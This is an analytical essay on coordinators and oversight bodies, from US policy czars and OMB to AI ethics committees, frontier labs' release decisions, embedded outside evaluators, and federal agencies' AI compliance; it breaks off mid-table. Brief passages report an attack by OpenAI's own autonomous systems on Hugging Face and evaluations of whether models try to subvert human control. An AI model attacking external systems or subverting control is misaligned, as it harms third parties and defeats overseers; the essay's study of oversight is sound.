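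In 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost much of its capacity without Congress changing the law. Trump said he wanted Bill Pulte, the acting director, to begin shrinking the office and that he might want to close it (CBS News, *Trump says he wants Bill Pulte to "start the process*, 2026). In June the cuts reached the staff who coordinate the agencies, and employees on loan were believed to have returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). In July Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction, hours before a vote on his successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). By November Clayton was asking some of the employees to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026).

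### Obama's policy czars

In 2009 Obama created White House posts for energy and climate change, health reform and urban affairs. Their holders were not confirmed by the Senate and had no statutory power over departments, but they could call meetings and speak for the president. According to History News Network, the White House said its czars coordinated departments and did not replace their authority.

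This resembled Roosevelt's plan for the modern White House staff, which he set up in 1939. His order said that his assistants should have no authority over anyone in a department and should never come between him and a department head. In practice, it is difficult for assistants to speak for a president without exercising some authority over departments and sometimes coming between the president and the department heads.

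Other officials and councils also had access to the president and could claim to know what he wanted. Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) quotes a reporter's list of those the climate office would have to get along with, which included the president's science and national security advisers, two White House councils, the head of the EPA and the Energy Secretary.

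The joint car standards were the climate office's best result. Carol Browner, who ran the office, had no authority to regulate cars, but her office kept the two agencies that did, the EPA and NHTSA, working together. The administration also wanted a law capping greenhouse gas emissions, but that failed in the Senate in 2010. A czar's access to the president is of limited use in the Senate because the president has no authority over senators.

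In *The Policy Czar Debate*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2012) judged the results of Obama's czars mixed, with as much success as frustration and failure. They concluded that the political and organisational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. They thought resistance had grown so strong that presidents should stop using czars, at least so prominently.

Their conclusion covers only the first part of Obama's presidency, and there is no common measure for weighing a better car regulation against a senator's anger. It is also hard to know what the departments would have done without a czar. But they describe a real drawback, which is that appointing a czar to show concern about a problem also gives the president's opponents a person to attack.

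### The Ebola coordinator

Obama appointed another czar in October 2014, after a traveller from Liberia died of Ebola in Dallas and two of his nurses caught the virus. The new coordinator, Ron Klain, was a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. Critics complained that he had no medical background, but his job was to get departments to work together, and the government already had plenty of doctors.

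Klain had no statutory powers over the departments. He reported to the president's national security and homeland security advisers, so even his access to the president was partly indirect. But the public was frightened, and the president wanted the problem solved. By early December the government had designated 35 hospitals to treat Ebola patients, and later that month Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money. The outbreak in the United States ended with no further spread, and Klain left in February 2015.

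The dates don't establish how much of this apparent success was his doing. Obama had ordered troops to West Africa in September, a month before the appointment, and health officials had already begun to change how hospitals protected their staff. The conditions were also unusually good for a coordinator. The task was narrow, everybody agreed on the goal, and departments had new money, so they didn't have to take it from one another. The German climate group had no new money and took years to produce a list.

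### Why departments obey the budget office

The drug czar and OMB both review departments' budgets, but only OMB can replace a department's figure with its own in the president's budget. A department that ignores the drug czar still sends its own figure to OMB, so the drug czar has to appeal to the president to change it. When a department disagrees with OMB, the department has to appeal. A president can hear only a few appeals, so the side whose figure stands without one will usually win.

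OMB's power over regulations has the same advantage. It doesn't depend on a department's goodwill, because a department that refuses to discuss its draft with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs only delays its own rule.

A czar's budget powers depend on the president and Congress. A department can take a budget dispute to the president, and Congress can ignore the president's proposal. All four agencies in the 1999 audit got more from Congress than the president had requested. Including emergency funds, the Pentagon's drug budget reached $937 million, close to the $950 million the drug czar had originally wanted.

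OMB is not a good substitute for a coordinator either. It can cut a wasteful programme, but that doesn't get two departments to design a better one together. Its aims can also conflict with a coordinator's. GAO noted in 2011 that the drug office may argue for more spending on drug programmes when OMB wants restraint. The two offices do sometimes work together. In June 2010 they and another White House council issued a joint memorandum on drug priorities, in which they told agencies to find savings to pay for any increases they proposed. A coordinator who lacks OMB's power can still use it by getting priorities into OMB's instructions.

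### Who holds a czar to account?

Critics object that unconfirmed czars escape democratic control. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for senior officers of the United States, and senators question them at hearings. According to a George Mason University (2012) interview about Sollenberger and Rozell's book, aides violate the Constitution if they make legally binding decisions without confirmation. Sollenberger and Rozell would abolish unconfirmed czar posts.

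Another complaint is practical. In 1971 Senator Ernest Hollings said that he used to ask the Secretary of Agriculture about food stamps but now had to see a White House aide. He had to see another aide about textiles, and so did the Secretary of Commerce. The secretaries were still legally responsible and could be summoned to explain decisions they had not made.

Defenders reply that an adviser has no legal authority to abuse. They argue that only the Constitution or Congress can confer that authority, so an aide who persuades a department head is no different from a senator's staff. They also say a confirmation vote would interfere with the president's right to choose his advisers. John Podesta, who ran Obama's transition, argued that problems affecting many agencies need a strong central place in the White House, and that having one could increase accountability. Vaughn (2014), in *The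 Contemporary Presidency Reconsidering Presidential Policy Czars*, asked whether czars are what their critics assume.

The Law & Liberty review also replies that the founders disagreed about what accountability required. Sollenberger and Rozell cite a congressman from 1789 who wanted the Senate to share control over officials. But he was arguing that the Senate should have a say in dismissing them, and he lost to James Madison, who thought officials would be more accountable if the president alone could fire them.

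The dispute is over whether an aide advises or decides, which is hard to see from outside. A cabinet secretary may treat a czar's suggestion as an order because he assumes the president is behind it. The constitutional objection to an unconfirmed czar grows stronger the more successful he is. A czar whom departments ignore does no constitutional harm but also coordinates nothing. Senate confirmation would largely resolve the objection, but it would slow the appointment. The Senate can take about four months to approve a nominee, which is as long as Klain's whole appointment lasted.

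Congress has tried to control czars through their pay. In spending laws for 2012 and 2014, it banned funding for four named posts, covering health reform, energy and climate change, the car industry and urban affairs. The White House protested that the president was entitled to advice from whomever he chose. An April 2011 law had contained almost the same ban, but by then Browner had left and the health reform director had moved to another White House job. The 2014 ban became law nine months before Obama appointed Klain, but it didn't prevent the appointment because it didn't cover the Ebola post.

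Such bans are therefore easy to avoid, though they do make a post more difficult politically. A 1978 law had a similar weakness. It capped certain White House aides at 100 but also let the president hire as many other employees as he thought appropriate.

### How long access lasts

Access to the leader can replace formal power for a while. Klain relied on it for about four months and Browner for about two years. The first director of the Office of Homeland Security relied on it for little more than a year, until Congress created a department. They left for different reasons, so these cases don't establish a rule, but none shows access alone working for a full presidential term.

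A czar who relies on the leader's backing is most effective when the task is short and the public is watching. Once the leader turns to something else, departments can send junior officials to the meetings and promise a paper next month, without ever defying the czar. The czar could complain, but each complaint uses up some of the leader's remaining attention. After the Ebola epidemic, the White House set up a permanent unit for global health security. In 2018, with no epidemic in the news, Trump's national security staff merged it into other units.

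Formal powers last longer than a president's support, though they don't guarantee influence. The drug office still certifies budgets after almost four decades, including years when it had no confirmed director and published no strategy. The intelligence director kept all his legal powers while his staff shrank. When a president loses interest, a coordinator without a statute may leave nothing behind, but one with a statute can keep the procedure going, and the next president may find a use for it.

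The drug czar's fight with the Pentagon shows how certification and access to the president can work together. Certification gave him a fixed date every year to object, a written record and a reason to take the matter to OMB, though it did not let him overrule the Secretary of Defense. He also sat in the Cabinet at the time, so the Pentagon could not assume that the president would never hear about the dispute.

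A czar whose only power is access should use it early, on something that will last without it, as Browner did with the car standards. She left the White House in 2011 and her office closed, but the joint rule she had pushed for covered cars through the 2016 model year, and the two agencies that wrote it had the legal power to enforce it.

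## Why some bodies stay symbolic: evidence from firms

A procedure can continue after it has lost its influence, as budget certification may have done in the years when the American drug office had no leader. Other bodies never have any influence. Organisation theorists explain such cases through decoupling, the gap between formal structure and daily practice.

Companies are a good place to study decoupling because some of the usual explanations don't apply to them. A company's divisions have no constitutional protection from its chief executive, and no legislature spreads power among them. Divisions can still refuse to cooperate, as PepsiCo's restaurant chains did, but the chief executive can order them to. If a company's AI committee changes nothing for years, its leaders are probably either content with that or not paying attention.

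### Structures built for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as committees and offices, because society has come to regard them as signs of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work.

Formal structures sometimes get in the way of daily work. The organisation then keeps the structure for outsiders to see and lets the work carry on separately. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, since an inspection would expose the gap between the two, and they assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

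Suppose a bank's customers and regulator expect it to have an AI ethics committee. The committee takes only a few meetings a year, and the bank gets most of the credit on the day it announces the members. Stopping a profitable lending model would cost the bank far more money, and few outsiders would ever hear about it. The lending division also still earns its bonuses by launching products. The committee can therefore end up with nothing to do even if nobody at the bank intended to deceive anyone.

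Law can encourage the same behaviour. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examines how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant and how to measure it. Many created equal opportunity offices and written rules, which were visible signs of effort. A law that told companies to ensure "appropriate oversight" of AI would leave them similar room to define compliance.

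Decoupling should therefore be most likely where outsiders can see the structure but not the decisions, where staff are rewarded for other work, and where nobody is responsible for checking progress. However, the theory is too easy to apply in hindsight, because any committee that achieved little can look ceremonial, including one that fought hard and lost.

### Symbolic, weak or young

A symbolic body seldom tries to change its members' decisions, while a weak one tries and usually loses. The American drug czar looked weak when the Pentagon refused his budget demand, but he fought for the money and got about half of it. A young body that hasn't tried may not yet have faced a decision it wanted to change.

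The number of products a committee rejects is a poor guide to whether it is symbolic. If a company's AI committee approves all 40 products it reviews in a year, it may be approving whatever it is sent. Or product teams may have learned what the committee dislikes and removed it before the review, as German officials do before they circulate a draft.

The history of each product is more revealing. An investigator could compare the version a team submitted with the version it launched, count the products that teams withdrew, and check what happened each time the committee asked for a delay. A weak committee's records contain requests that executives refused, while a symbolic committee's minutes show members who "noted" or "welcomed" things. If the committee has reviewed only two minor products, it is too early to judge, but that should no longer be an excuse after its first serious dispute.

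Whether a committee stays symbolic doesn't depend on why it was founded. One chief executive may found a committee sincerely and then lose interest, while another may found one to quiet press criticism and find that its members take the job seriously.

### What worked in 708 workplaces

The best statistical evidence on committees in firms comes from a study of workforce diversity, not AI. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compares seven measures that American employers took to bring more women and black people into management. It combines employers' mandatory annual workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace adopted each measure. The data cover 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace.

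| Approach | Measures, with share of workplaces using them in 2002 | What followed in management |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible | Affirmative action plan (63%), committee or task force (19%), full-time diversity staff (11%) | The broadest increases in diversity |
| Change managers' behaviour | Diversity training (39%), rating managers on diversity (19%) | No general increase |
| Reduce isolation | Networking programmes (19%), mentoring (11%) | Modest changes |

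Diversity committees typically brought together people from different departments and ranks to oversee the firm's efforts, suggest remedies and monitor progress. At the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, for example, a task force set up ongoing groups to analyse the gap between men and women, recommend steps and track the results.

White women gained most from the measures overall, followed by black women and then black men. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible. Kalev and colleagues think this is because people tend to put production quotas and financial targets ahead of a shared goal that is nobody's main job.

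The study reported effects as changes in odds, which can make them sound larger than they are. The odds are the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who don't. In a workplace with the average shares for 2002, a measure that raised a group's odds by 25 percent would increase white women's share of management jobs from 26 percent to about 30.5 percent, or black women's share from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. The researchers also couldn't tell how senior the new managers were, because the federal figures put everyone from the lowest managers to top executives in a single category.

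Progressive employers may be more likely both to set up committees and to promote women, so the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, as Napolio did with pairs of agencies. They looked at the makeup of management a year after employers adopted the measures. The findings did not change when they waited two, three or four years instead, or when they excluded data from before 1990, because managers might not reliably remember what they had adopted in those years.

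This method can't separate the effect of a committee from the effect of a firm's new commitment to promoting women. A new chief executive with that commitment may set up a committee and pressure managers in the same year, and the method will attribute the results of both to the committee. The study also recorded only whether a committee existed, regardless of its powers. Its average therefore includes both active and idle committees, and the active ones may have done better than that average suggests.

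Still, most of these committees were probably not just for show, because they did much better than training, which employers also had reasons to want for appearance's sake. Kalev told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people wrongly assume the way to solve a problem is "just to reverse the cause", for example by training managers out of their prejudices.

### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson is that someone needs to be responsible for the goal. A company that responds to AI risk by making every engineer take an online course relies on the kind of measure that did worst in the study. The federal rules for contractors also required the person in charge of affirmative action to have authority, resources and access to top management, much the same things that separate strong czars from weak ones.

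An AI committee may not do as well as a diversity committee with the same powers. The diversity committees could track a number that each employer had to report every year, but there is no such number for AI risk. The worst harms may be rare, fall on people outside the company and appear years after the decision that caused them, so a committee can go a long time without knowing whether it is doing any good.

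AI committees are also likely to conflict more sharply with the company's main business than diversity efforts do. Promoting more women seldom requires a firm to stop selling something, whereas an AI committee may have to ask for a delay to a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, just as a competitor is about to release its own model. The diversity study provides little evidence on whether a committee without formal powers can secure such a delay.

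### What AI ethics staff told interviewers

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The interviews suggest that people in these roles often failed to get their way. Much of the work they described was reactive, prompted by bad publicity or outside pressure. Employees often did ethics work on top of their official jobs, and it rarely counted toward promotion.

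*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. It found open decoupling, meaning that companies had policies but these did not reliably affect practice. This was because product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the ethics staff depended on. Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised background.

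Both studies relied on people who cared enough about the subject to work on it, and who may notice their defeats more than their successes. A product manager might describe the same meetings as useful advice. But the obstacles the participants reported fit the theory, and the problem of metrics also fits the evidence on turf wars, since people do what their superiors measure.

Google's outside council failed for a different reason. In March 2019 the company announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google cancelled the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. The council never met, so nobody can know whether it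 would have been symbolic. Closing a body down is much easier than making one work, but the episode shows that employees can be strong enough to close one.

More recent survey evidence suggests that responsibility has moved up the hierarchy but is still not very clear. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 28 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI said that the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 percent named the board. On average, respondents said that two leaders shared the job. Shared ownership might bring in more support, or it might let each leader assume that the other is watching. McKinsey also found that oversight by the chief executive was correlated with larger self-reported profits from AI. This is some evidence that the chief executive's attention matters, but profit is the wrong measure for a body whose job includes rejecting some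 uses of AI.

### Who can delay a model

The companies that build the most capable models have written down who decides on a release. Their 2025 documents describe similar processes, in which specialists review the evidence and make a recommendation, and senior executives decide.

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the reviewers were a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group made recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask for information and review decisions, and the board could reverse those decisions. In 2024 OpenAI had said the committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

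Anthropic gave the release decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was one of the company's founders, so he had more standing than the ethics staff in the interviews. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the two had to share a decision to go ahead, along with the evidence, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. They had to do this before the release, which gave the board and the trust a chance to object.

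Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) left the final decision to the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. They were to receive the test results and a recommendation with the reasons for deployment.

None of the specialist groups in these documents had clearance power like the White House's over draft regulations. Each could be overruled by an executive who also had to worry about revenue. At OpenAI and Anthropic, though, a board stood above that executive and had a right to information, so overruling the specialists carried some risk. The important question is how often boards have used these powers, and companies seldom publish enough to answer it.

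One case suggests that even a written requirement for review can fail. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that, according to a former OpenAI employee, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that some of the tests had included it and that the board had approved them only afterward. Review after launch, like consultation after an agency has made up its mind, has little influence on the decision. The public learned of the tests only because the former employee talked to a reporter.

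### When people take the symbol seriously

A symbolic body can gain real power if staff and outsiders insist that the company meant what it said, because the company must then either give the body some influence or admit that it was for show. On this view, critics who dismiss every new committee as symbolic lose a chance to put this pressure on the company.

Kalev and colleagues found that certain diversity programmes worked better at firms subject to federal affirmative action rules, where an outside agency could check on them. They also cite an earlier study of more than 3,000 federal contractors by Jonathan Leonard, who found that employers' written hiring goals had positive effects even though virtually no employer met them. This suggests that the goals were more than empty promises.

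In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described the change from inside an American primary school. The school had long accepted the idea of accountability without letting it disturb the classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce the formal rules that already existed, it caused turmoil among teachers who were used to running their own rooms.

Someone has to object when a company breaks a promise, but employees who do so may harm their careers. The ethics workers in the 2023 interviews faced this risk when they raised problems. Google's employees were safer because thousands of them signed together against an unpopular appointment, but it is harder to unite that many people behind a two-month delay to a model most of them have never tested. Outsiders don't depend on the company for promotion, but they usually can't see enough to know when it has broken a promise.

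### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way around that problem. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge that month. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that his pledge followed the disclosure of details about an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

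OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. The safety group Apollo Research argued that this was too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also pointed out that many risks depend on the controls and habits around a model as much as on the model itself. Testers who work off-site can't see whether staff follow the company's rules, which is where decoupling would occur.

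The terms that followed differ a good deal. The table covers three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
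| What the company can keep out of the report | Sensitive information in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can reveal about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

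METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's findings. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners are backed by a regulator with legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

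OpenAI also admitted METR, to study its largest training run of a particular type, and Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it puts less outside pressure on the company than a report written for the public.

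### What METR could and couldn't publish

An assessment published in November is the first real indication of how much pressure these arrangements can exert. A METR team spent 11 weeks, most of them before the October announcement, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team saw internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

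METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress shouldn't help developers speed up. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive applies to a given redaction.

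METR's right to disclose the redactions helps with this. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

The same project found that Anthropic expressed less certainty privately than publicly about the speed-up from AI. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

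The difference between "less than two" and "1.97" is small, and the public statement may have been literally true, but the difference mattered because it bore on how close the company was to danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison without access to the private report.

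Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) brought the findings to a general audience the same day, and NPR reported that they had prompted calls for new regulation. The prospect of regulation puts more serious pressure on a company than a critical blog post does.

There is some sign that Anthropic responds to these reviews. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the public version to change in the ways its updated review anticipated. Revising a report is a real response to an outsider, but a company gives up much less by doing so than by delaying a model. None of these documents describes Anthropic postponing a release or adding a safeguard because of METR, so the evidence so far doesn't show that anyone acted differently beyond revising a report.

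### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the October arrangement began. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

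The November reports weaken the first objection a little, since METR's friends at Anthropic can't have enjoyed reading that the company may have passed its own warning threshold. But nobody can know what METR would have written if it had no friends there, and the objection about revocation remains. Anthropic would look bad if it revoked METR's access, especially after promising it so publicly, but that protects METR only as long as the company cares more about looking bad than about whatever METR has found.

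Funding could also become a problem. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled system for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. A consulting firm whose business depends on access to AI companies has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with them.

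### OpenAI's narrower door

OpenAI's programme fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

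The limits on talking to staff worry me less as a matter of principle than the restrictions on using what they say.

Employees usually know where practice departs from policy, which documents often don't show. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who wanted to report that a safety review had become a formality would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

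Transluce's terms create a different gap. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results on such models. Apollo had argued in September that some of the most severe risks may arise from these models long before a release, so the public will learn least about the stage where the reason for assessment is strongest.

One clause partly makes up for this. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly if talking to OpenAI's executives doesn't help. The committee normally depends on those executives for much of what it knows, so a second source makes it harder for the executives to present a weak safety review as a strong one. If the committee still has the power to delay releases, which OpenAI described in 2024, it could act on what it learns. The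 clause may do more good than the public report if the committee's members are willing to use their power.

Altman's public promise of access like an employee's has become a standard for judging the programme. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any, but insisted that the pilot did not meet that promise. He could make this complaint only because the promise was public. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the access OpenAI grants then will show whether such complaints have any effect.

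It is too early to call OpenAI's arrangements symbolic, because Transluce's six weeks were due to start only in December 2026 and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. The arrangements will face a fair test when an assessor finds something that would be expensive to fix. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer the objection that a company can withdraw its invitation whenever it likes.

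## Coordinating how government departments use AI

Laws and presidential orders often require government departments to publish what they do with AI. This makes governments easier to check than AI companies, because outsiders have to trust much of what a company says about its own oversight. In the United States, researchers and auditors have used the published information to count how many of the government's AI rules its agencies followed.

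American agencies use AI for tasks such as analysing weather hazards, fighting fraud and processing feedback from veterans. Some uses are more sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists warns that if people think AI puts cost control ahead of care in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, they will quickly lose confidence in government AI generally.

### The American machinery

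Congress or the president sets AI requirements for American agencies, and OMB, the White House budget office, turns them into instructions. A 2022 law, for example, required OMB to make agencies keep public lists of how they use AI. Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, who coordinates its use of AI, promotes new uses and manages the risks. These officers meet in the Chief AI Officers Council.

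The officers and their council date from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. OMB chaired the council, which first met that December. The council coordinates, while OMB issues binding instructions through its memoranda. The council has no authority over AI in national security systems, which presidents handle separately. In June 2026, for example, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

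Most federal chief AI officers have another job. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) identified 80 officers by name in October 2024, and 71 of them held another post, such as chief information officer. Some officers defended this arrangement in interviews, saying that an insider already knows the agency's systems and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post, partly because answering Congress, auditors and journalists takes so much time.

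Few chief AI officers had much money. The Defense Department asked Congress for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer in 2025, but the other agencies that requested funds for such an office asked for an average of $270,000, which might pay for one or two people.

### What happened to 45 earlier requirements

Before Biden's order, three documents set most of the government's duties on AI. An executive order from 2019 promoted AI research and directed agencies to plan how they would regulate the technology. A second order, from December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list their uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI, and for a new federal job category for AI specialists.

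Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went through these documents line by line and listed every action they required. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each action had been carried out. They resolved ambiguous cases in the agencies' favour and counted late work as done.

| Document | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
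|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The public record showed that agencies had met only 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27 percent. For another 26, it didn't show whether agencies had met them, often because nobody had to report on the work. The remaining seven were clear failures, including OMB's guidance on buying and using AI, which was due in October 2021. Other agencies were supposed to write plans based on that guidance, so OMB's delay held them up too.

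Deadlines made little difference. Agencies had carried out 7 of the 26 requirements with a deadline and 5 of the 19 without one, about a quarter of each. The gap was slightly larger for the two executive orders alone, at 7 of 22 with a deadline and 4 of 17 without. All seven clear failures had deadlines, but that is partly because a requirement without a deadline cannot be late.

The lists of AI uses are a better test, because the 2020 order told agencies to publish them. Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 168 had no list. Some may have had nothing to report, so the researchers also looked at 49 that an earlier study had found using or trying out AI, and 23 of those had no list either.

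Existing lists of AI uses had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, even though the agency ran a public website about it. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, although a fourth had boasted of more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff, expertise and committed leaders, made worse by vague orders. They don't rule out that agencies saw AI as peripheral to their work, or expected the 2020 order to lapse because Trump issued it after losing the election.

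Shortly after the researchers released an early version of their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted a list or an explanation. If the findings prompted them to post, some agencies could have complied earlier and had delayed only because they saw no urgency.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

Two years later, GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 requirements of Executive Order 14110 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

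The two results are hard to compare because GAO chose and checked its requirements differently. Lawrence and colleagues included everything in their three documents, even vague duties with no obvious end. GAO picked 13 of more than 100 requirements, all due by the end of March 2024, with clear products and effects across the government. It also asked the responsible offices for documents and interviewed their officials, whereas the earlier researchers had only public sources. Some of the 26 unknown cases in the earlier study might have counted as successes if the researchers had been able to ask officials.

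GAO's standard for full implementation was sometimes generous. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for approving AI tools faster. It published the framework on 27 June, and GAO still counted the requirement as fully implemented. Another requirement was only that a board "consider" giving AI projects priority for funding, and GAO counted it after officials said the board had discussed this at two meetings. GAO also counted a requirement that OMB issue instructions for listing AI uses, although the only version OMB had issued dated from early 2023, months before the order, and the update was still a draft when GAO checked.

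A more important difference is that all 13 tasks belonged to offices at the centre, meaning the White House and agencies that provide hiring or other services to the whole government. Their tasks included setting up a task force, convening a council and writing guidance. None of the 13 required the Department of Agriculture or the Department of Justice to change how it used AI. The result therefore shows that the central offices completed their own tasks on time, or nearly, but it provides little evidence about whether departments followed their lead.

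GAO's other work suggests that departments were slower. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting AI requirements. By August 2024, just before GAO published the perfect score of 13 out of 13, agencies had carried out four. Eleven months later the number was still four, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). This comparison is unfair to departments, since GAO makes recommendations only where it has found a problem. Still, the gap between the two results shows that the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

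### Two sets of plans

Wang and colleagues offer a better comparison. The 2019 order and Biden's order both required agencies to publish a plan for following OMB's guidance, but the results were very different.

| | Plans for regulating AI | Plans for using AI |
|---|---|---|
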